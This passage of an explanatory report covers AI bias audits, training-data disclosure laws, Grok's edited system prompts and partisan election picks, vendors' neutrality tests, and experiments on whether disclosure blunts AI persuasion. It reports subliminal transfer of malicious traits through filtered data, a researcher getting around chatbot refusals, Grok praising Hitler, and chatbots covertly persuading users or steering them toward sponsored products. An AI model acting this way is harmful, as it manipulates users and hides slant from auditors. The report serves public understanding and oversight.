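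The gaps could come from the mix of candidates, the platform or the staff, and Galdón-Clavell says the data cannot show which. TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, and the agency kept no record of the keywords its staff used. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the records. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

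The audit's statistical tests look more certain than they are because one candidate can appear in many pairings. The author works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and the paper recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators, which such firms could sell. Even so, the agency would have had no reason to look for the gaps in full-time and better-paid work from the overall figures alone.

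### When privacy protection hides a bias

Dividing records into smaller groups can expose a hidden gap, but it also makes gaps that arise by chance more common. The Barcelona data contained only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, of which about ten (3.5%) were shortlisted. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that standard fairness measures often raise false alarms in groups defined by several traits at once, and proposes calculating the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size.

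Privacy rules can make the problem worse. Auditors need to know people's race, sex and age to compare groups, but these are among the details that people most want to protect. An organisation may therefore remove some records, add random errors, or replace records with invented ones before sharing them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how much such changes mislead an auditor. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York, then compared audits at three levels of access to the data.

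| What the auditor receives | Real audit with similar access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | Dutch human rights institute, on childcare benefits | Cannot investigate beyond the counts supplied |
| Individual records with the system's decisions | ProPublica, on COMPAS | Small samples and missing details distort the result |
| Individual records without the decisions | La Quadrature du Net, on French family benefits | Must first build a copy of the system |

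Small samples sometimes suggested bias against the wrong group. When the parole model flagged Black people 7 percentage points more often than white people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records suggested a bias against white people, as did 25% of samples of 500 records. Removing a single important input could also mislead an auditor who ran the model on the incomplete records. Where the real gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller.

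The most damage came from synthetic data, which a program makes by learning the statistical patterns in real records and generating fictional people who resemble them. The researchers tried four such programs, and whenever the model had a racial gap, the synthetic records understated it. One program, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment looked equal whether the real gap was small or large. A vendor that gave an auditor only synthetic records could appear cooperative while hiding its system's bias, perhaps unknowingly.

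Totals protected by differential privacy worked much better. This method adds random noise to published figures to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A lower value of the setting ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. In these experiments, the typical error in each count was about 1/ε people. With ε at 0.5, a true count of 300 might appear as 298 or 302, which hardly affects a comparison between large groups. Audits of 1,000 records were reliable with ε at about 0.5, and audits of more than 5,000 stayed reliable with ten times as much noise.

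Protecting privacy is therefore compatible with detecting bias when an auditor wants a few comparisons between large groups. The Dutch institute worked only from totals, and its findings served as evidence of discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Privacy protection is a bigger obstacle to studying small minorities, because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more, and to finding the cause of bias, which requires individual records. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports audited a welfare-fraud model, officials cited privacy in refusing to say which people had committed fraud, so the journalists could compare how often the model flagged each group but not how often it was wrong. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing protected totals by default and giving auditors access to fuller records under secure conditions.

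### Audits of the LAION image sets

The best-known test of openness in training data involves LAION, a German non-profit that publishes lists of links to web images with their captions. Its LAION-400M set has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B, released in 2022, has more than five billion. Stability AI and its partners used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In *Multimodal Datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe searched the smaller set for ordinary words describing women of different nationalities and ethnicities. Many of these words returned pornography. The researchers also found racist slurs and images of rape. LAION added automatic ratings for sexual content to its later release and advised against using it for finished commercial products, but left users to filter the images.

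In 2023 Birhane and colleagues compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in an English subset of LAION-5B that has two billion image-caption pairs. The share of captions that a program for detecting hateful language rated as hateful was nearly 12% higher in the larger set, so collecting more data had not diluted the hateful content.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), a further study by Birhane's team, examined how the data affected the behaviour of models. Other researchers had trained openly available models of the same design on both datasets, so the team could compare the datasets' effects. They showed the models standard portraits and asked them to choose among labels that included "criminal". Among the larger models, training on two billion pairs instead of 400 million raised the probability of that label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. Among the smaller models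 the probability fell, so inspecting the data alone would not have predicted the result.

LAION reacted most strongly to a finding about illegal material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew its datasets within days. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers had helped to identify. The withdrawal did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the data.

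LAION's openness exposed it to criticism that closed rivals largely escaped. OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs behind CLIP, its model for matching images with text, so outsiders could not audit them in the same way. Some of the criticism also applied to Google, which had trained its Imagen generator on LAION-400M as well as private data. In 2022, Google mentioned the slurs and stereotypes in LAION's data when explaining why it would not release Imagen to the public. The audit of open data had influenced a closed system, but Google's private images remained unexamined.

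A closed dataset can contain a bias that only its owner can find. In 2022 OpenAI disclosed that removing sexual and violent images from the data for its DALL·E 2 generator had also removed many pictures of women. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, while "man" became only 6% less frequent. OpenAI gave the remaining images different weights in training to compensate, but outsiders could not verify the problem or the fix.

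### What vendors must now publish about training data

Laws in the EU and California now require vendors to describe their training data, though not to release it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary using an official template. The summary covers the types and approximate amount of data, the main public datasets, and any use of licensed material, customers' data or AI-generated data. For data collected from the web, large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

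California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets. They must give the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and the collection dates, and say whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material and whether they used synthetic data.

Neither law requires a vendor to report how many examples come from each group of people or how the data portrays them. From a list of websites, a reader might infer that a model was trained mostly on English-language or American sources. Birhane and her colleagues needed access to LAION's images and captions to make their findings, which a list of websites would not have revealed.

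xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the California law in December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too vaguely to show that the required summary would reveal any.

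### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even complete access to training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

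Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers took a model that had learned to give malicious answers and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on ordinary number lists.

The effect appears to depend on the two models sharing the same starting weights, and it mostly disappeared when they did not. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the first model's weights have shifted from the shared starting point by an amount Δ, which represents its new trait. For a given input, this changes its output by approximately JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. Training the copy to imitate that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and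 the original shift is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a small training step never moves the copy away from the first model, whatever the input is about. Training the copy to imitate the first model's number lists can therefore also bring its animal preferences closer to the first model's.

The researchers asked other language models to examine the data, but those models could not reliably detect the trait. The experiments used deliberately created preferences and malice, so they don't show how often political or racial slants spread this way in commercial training. But vendors often train new models on the output of older ones, and an auditor could read every line of that output and still miss a bias in it. Knowing which model produced the data would be more useful, because the auditor could then test both models for the same slant. In its template, the EU asks vendors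 to name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic data, while California requires them only to disclose whether they used such data.

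## Do published instructions and neutrality tests reveal political steering of chatbots?

A vendor can give a chatbot a political slant without changing its training data. After this initial training, the vendor tunes the model by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in its Claude models since early 2024, including answering in such a way that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another vendor could reward partisan answers in the same way. The vendor also gives the chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt at the start of each conversation, and any web sources the chatbot finds shape its answers too.

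A published system prompt shows only the chatbot's standing instructions. These are still worth seeing because a vendor can rewrite them in minutes, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. An owner who dislikes one of the chatbot's answers can change it the same day by editing the instructions.

### How xAI came to publish Grok's prompts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on X. In February 2025, users discovered that an edit to its system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed the edit on a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

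On 14 May 2025 someone at xAI edited the prompt again, and Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reported that the company responded by tightening the review and publishing the prompts on GitHub.

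Publishing the instructions proved useful within two months. In early July users complained that Grok had moved to the right. It had told one that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, could point to a likely cause in the new prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

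The public record of Grok's instructions did not stop xAI from telling it to be politically incorrect, or reveal the danger in time. Within days of the change, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

That month users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said this was wrong for an AI meant to seek the truth. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the instruction xAI added, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone reading the prompts could see this fix, but people had to watch Grok answer questions to find the problem.

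### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times used the published prompts to recreate Grok's earlier behaviour. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface that software developers use. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts pushed the answers markedly left, and that the company reversed this days later.

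One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer for lack of "neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. With the July prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

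The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* concludes that the slant of the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison supports this fairly well, since the main difference between the two versions was the prompt. The underlying model may still be slanted, because the comparison shows only that it resembled its rivals, which may have a slant of their own.

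Reading the prompts would not have been enough to predict how the answers changed. Many answers on abortion and discrimination moved left, but someone who saw "politically incorrect" in the instructions would probably have predicted a move to the right.

### Is the published prompt the one in use?

An experiment like this works only if the vendor has published the real prompt, and xAI's record has at least one gap. When the company explained the antisemitic posts, it blamed several lines of the prompt, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this line was not in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested publishing each new one automatically when it went live.

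Other vendors disclose less, or only part. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and logs the changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and the published prompts do not apply to its API.

An outsider could run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those of the live chatbot. A large difference would be suspicious, although web searches and the randomness in a model's answers could also cause one. The tester would miss a secret instruction about a single politician unless they happened to ask about that person. Kroll and colleagues proposed sealed commitments for decision rules. These could in principle show that a vendor had not rewritten a prompt after committing to it, but the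 vendor would still have to prove that the live model had received that prompt.

### Grok before the 2026 midterm elections

xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, has kept a public collection of prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry written about a year after xAI created the collection, describes it as covering the chat assistant and the bot on X. Developers who build on Grok through the API get something else.

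In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found that every request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of input that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh said these might be "hidden instructions", but they might equally be harmless technical text, and nobody outside Grok's developer can tell which.

Convovo discovered this while testing whom the models would vote for. Its researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 US races, without hedging. The researchers asked about each race three times and let the models search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) gives the counts behind the headline percentages, and the remaining figures follow from those counts.

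| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

Among answers that named a candidate from either main party, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all 1,437 answers, the figures are 75% and 66%. The pattern usually held even in districts that heavily favored the other party. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

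The models also searched differently. Grok's results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

Parikh then turned off web search for 30 races and supplied the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to pick in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights" and that Grok's came from how it searched.

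His conclusion about Grok goes further than the test allows. Grok generated its own search terms, so something in its weights or in the unseen input must have led to them. In a larger test without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and a refusal doesn't show which candidate it would have favoured. 林承志 points out that the researchers changed two things at once in that test, removing search and supplying the names and parties.

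OpenAI objected that using a developer interface and demanding a single name does not reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots did refuse the question, but Parikh said he later got around those refusals with simple prompts and received much the same recommendations. The more important result for openness is that a slant may enter through searches, which a published prompt need not mention.

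### Vendors' own neutrality tests

Since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of their models' political behaviour. In principle, these tests can detect a slant whatever its source.

Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposite sides of the same topic, such as a request for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A model scores badly on even-handedness if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test separately records how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers.

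| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The prompt differences in the last column weaken the comparison. Anthropic prompted Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no instructions, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the scores.

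Using a Claude model to grade other Claude models creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which a reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Two rival models ranked above Claude, which also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rigged the grading.

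But graders can agree on the results of a flawed test. Anthropic chose the topics, wrote the grading rules, and trains Claude towards the same ideal that the rules reward. The test also mainly measures how well a model serves each side when asked. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the same party to every undecided voter. So Grok 4's score of 96% doesn't contradict the later Grok's preference for Republicans.

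OpenAI's test looks for bias in the answer itself. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 marks each answer between 0 (no bias) and 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
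- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, the worst of which was o3 at 0.138. Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. That figure includes every reply, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI left web search out of the test, and Convovo's results suggest that search can matter a great deal.

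Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how much of their tests others can check. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test or change the grader. OpenAI's article contains sample questions and a shortened version of the instructions, so others can imitate the test but not reproduce the scores. Even a public test becomes less useful as models improve at it. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Anthropic's newer models scored 95% and 96% by April 2026, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

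### Outside measurements disagree

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Perceived slant doesn't prove bias, since an accurate answer can sound partisan to someone who dislikes it. But a vendor that grades its model with another model can miss slant that readers notice.

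A test of longer conversations produced a different ranking. Vetto, which tests AI models, had a simulated user discuss politics with each model for 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged the results. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. An earlier Gemini had come first in Anthropic's test, which scores a single reply to a single prompt. Vetto tested newer models against stricter standards, so the two rankings don't contradict each other.

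Barmettler (2026), in *Invisible Coalition Partner*, found that the kind of question also matters. On abstract political questionnaires, 66 models came out centre-left. When asked to vote on actual Swiss referendums, they moved to the centre and tended to favour the status quo. One model, from the French company Mistral, approved 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language few people speak. A vendor free to choose its test could probably find one on which its model looks neutral.

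### The US rule on "unbiased" models

The US government now asks vendors for this kind of evidence. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal purchases of large language models to those that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Publishing a prompt might therefore protect a vendor, because the rule could allow a slant that the vendor has disclosed.

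*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's instructions to agencies from its director, Vought (2025), sets two levels of disclosure. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, its data or the whole system, user guidance, and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, content filters, bias test methods and results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where possible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

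The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has required contractors since May 2026 to test their AI systems for political and demographic bias, recheck them every year, and fix at their own expense any bias the government identifies. On request, contractors must also describe their system prompts and provide summaries of their test results. The department can withhold payment if they fail to comply. For now, it exempts the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

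The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has proposed a clause of its own. Its March 2026 draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, so contractors would have to ensure neutrality. The same draft exempted trade secrets from the documents they would have to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors were still commenting on the proposal in August.

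Supporters can argue that the rule gives disclosure consequences beyond embarrassing press coverage, because an agency can stop paying xAI. The wording of the Energy Department's clause also protects every party and viewpoint equally.

Critics doubt that the government wants neutrality in both directions. The order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, and Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) quotes the March draft's description of these ideas as "dogmas". A vendor that wants federal business therefore has a reason to avoid answers the administration might dislike, including accurate ones about discrimination. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's publication of its neutrality test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", though the company had been reporting political bias results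 since February 2025, before the order.

Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy, objects instead that the rule is too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for sending users' complaints to the vendor rather than the government. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use.

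Agencies could already test directly whether the rule reduces slant or adds a new one by running the same public test on the government and commercial versions of each model. Outsiders can't make this comparison because, as Hickok notes, the public cannot see the versions that vendors supply to the government or the results of any tests on them.

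## Does telling people about bias or persuasion protect them?

A vendor that publishes a chatbot's instructions or labels an advertisement relies on users to resist the influence once they know about it. Psychologists have some reason to think people can. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them draw on what they know about such attempts and become harder to persuade.

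Older experiments on disclosure were less encouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in several jars, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. The researchers paid some advisers when people guessed accurately and others when people guessed high. Among advisers who profited from high guesses, those who had to disclose this suggested figures about $4 higher than those who didn't. People who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed less accurately than people who weren't told. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or may have inflated their advice because they expected people to discount it.

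Explaining how a system works can also fail to help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output for a new apartment, but no better, and sometimes worse, at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them.

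### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete assistant whose suggested words favoured one side. Their posts shifted towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others then tested whether a warning would prevent this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. An AI assistant suggested pro-testing phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, people offered these suggestions ended up with views nearly half a point closer to the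 assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before giving them a biased assistant to help write an essay on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others right after it. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who were told nothing about the bias, a result the senior author, Mor Naaman, also discussed in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

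The warning's failure surprised the researchers. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them, so a warning seemed likely to tell them something they didn't know. Williams-Ceci offers several possible reasons why slanted writing changes opinions. For example, people may adjust their views to match what they have just written, or infer their views from it. If either is right, knowing about the assistant's bias might not undo the change. But the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured opinions only shortly after the writing.

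Correcting specific claims seems to work better than telling people that the source was biased. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Chatbots told to argue for the theory raised belief in it substantially, and later corrections reversed the increase. A correction gives people a reason to drop a particular claim, whereas a debriefing leaves them to work out which opinions to revise. Conspiracy theories also make factual claims, which are easier to refute than an opinion on the death penalty. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, without requiring users to do anything.

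### Labels on AI-written messages

Another common proposal is to label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label.

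The messages in the experiment raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between messages with an AI label and messages with no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the difference was so small. The experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two, but not one large enough to make labels a defence against persuasion. Older readers, however, responded less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label.

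Other experiments have found that labels matter more. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they believed an AI had written them. But people who rate an argument as weak may still be swayed by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views directly.

Readers in the experiment may have been reasonable to ignore the label, because it identified the message's author but not the author's purpose. Learning that an AI wrote a message gives a reader no particular reason to think it one-sided, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages.

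### Chatbots that favour sponsored products

Labels on advertisements do reveal a purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested them on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

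| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

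Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. With the persuasive chatbot, the warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The persuasive chatbot had raised the share by 39 points compared with the search page, so even a 12-point fall would have removed less than a third of the increase. This comparison is a little less reliable because the researchers tested the labels in a second study two weeks after the first.

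The chatbots' tactics may partly explain this. They praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A "Sponsored" label identifies the book being promoted but doesn't alert readers to the lukewarm descriptions of its rivals. The label also had almost no effect on the chatbots' tactics, although a chatbot occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. In contrast, the human advisers in the coin experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their interest.

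Participants could also trade their book for a dollar, and the researchers offered the choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade, including the group that had seen labels all along. Most people who had first chosen the book over the dollar still did. Someone who reads the label and takes the book anyway may have made a good decision. A free e-book is also a low-stakes choice, and a mortgage or a medical treatment would be a harder test of whether disclosure protects people.

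Commercial chatbots have so far kept most advertising apart from their answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says tests began in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Labelled ads appear below answers, and the company says they come from a separate system and don't influence what ChatGPT writes. It excludes political advertising and doesn't show ads in conversations about health or politics. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised to label ads as "sponsored". By the end of June it had changed the label to "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026).

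This arrangement resembles the search page in the experiment more than the persuasive chatbot, but OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad. Users know that a business is paying for the agent. The participants who saw labels also knew about the sponsorship, and more than half of them chose a sponsored book.

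### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot company that wanted to shift its users' politics would probably not tell them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test how much such a company might change users' views. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

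One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. On that measure, the covert campaign shifted 1% of votes, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the single open conversation shifted 21%.

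People rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than other people rated a chatbot that discussed autumn, but they still changed their minds. This is some evidence against the idea that exposing persuasion protects people from it. An argument can be convincing even when its purpose is obvious.

However, the experiment did not compare the same persuasion with and without disclosure. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers estimated that the covert arguments shifted the views of people they reached by about 0.07 standard deviations. This was still far less than the shift after the open conversation, but a brief mention is a weaker treatment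 than a debate. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, before it had time to fade.

In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. So covert argument can work reasonably well once people are talking about the subject. But the researchers' main finding is that people rarely have such conversations in ordinary use, which limits how much a vendor can persuade them, whether or not it discloses anything.

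### Warnings that reduced persuasion

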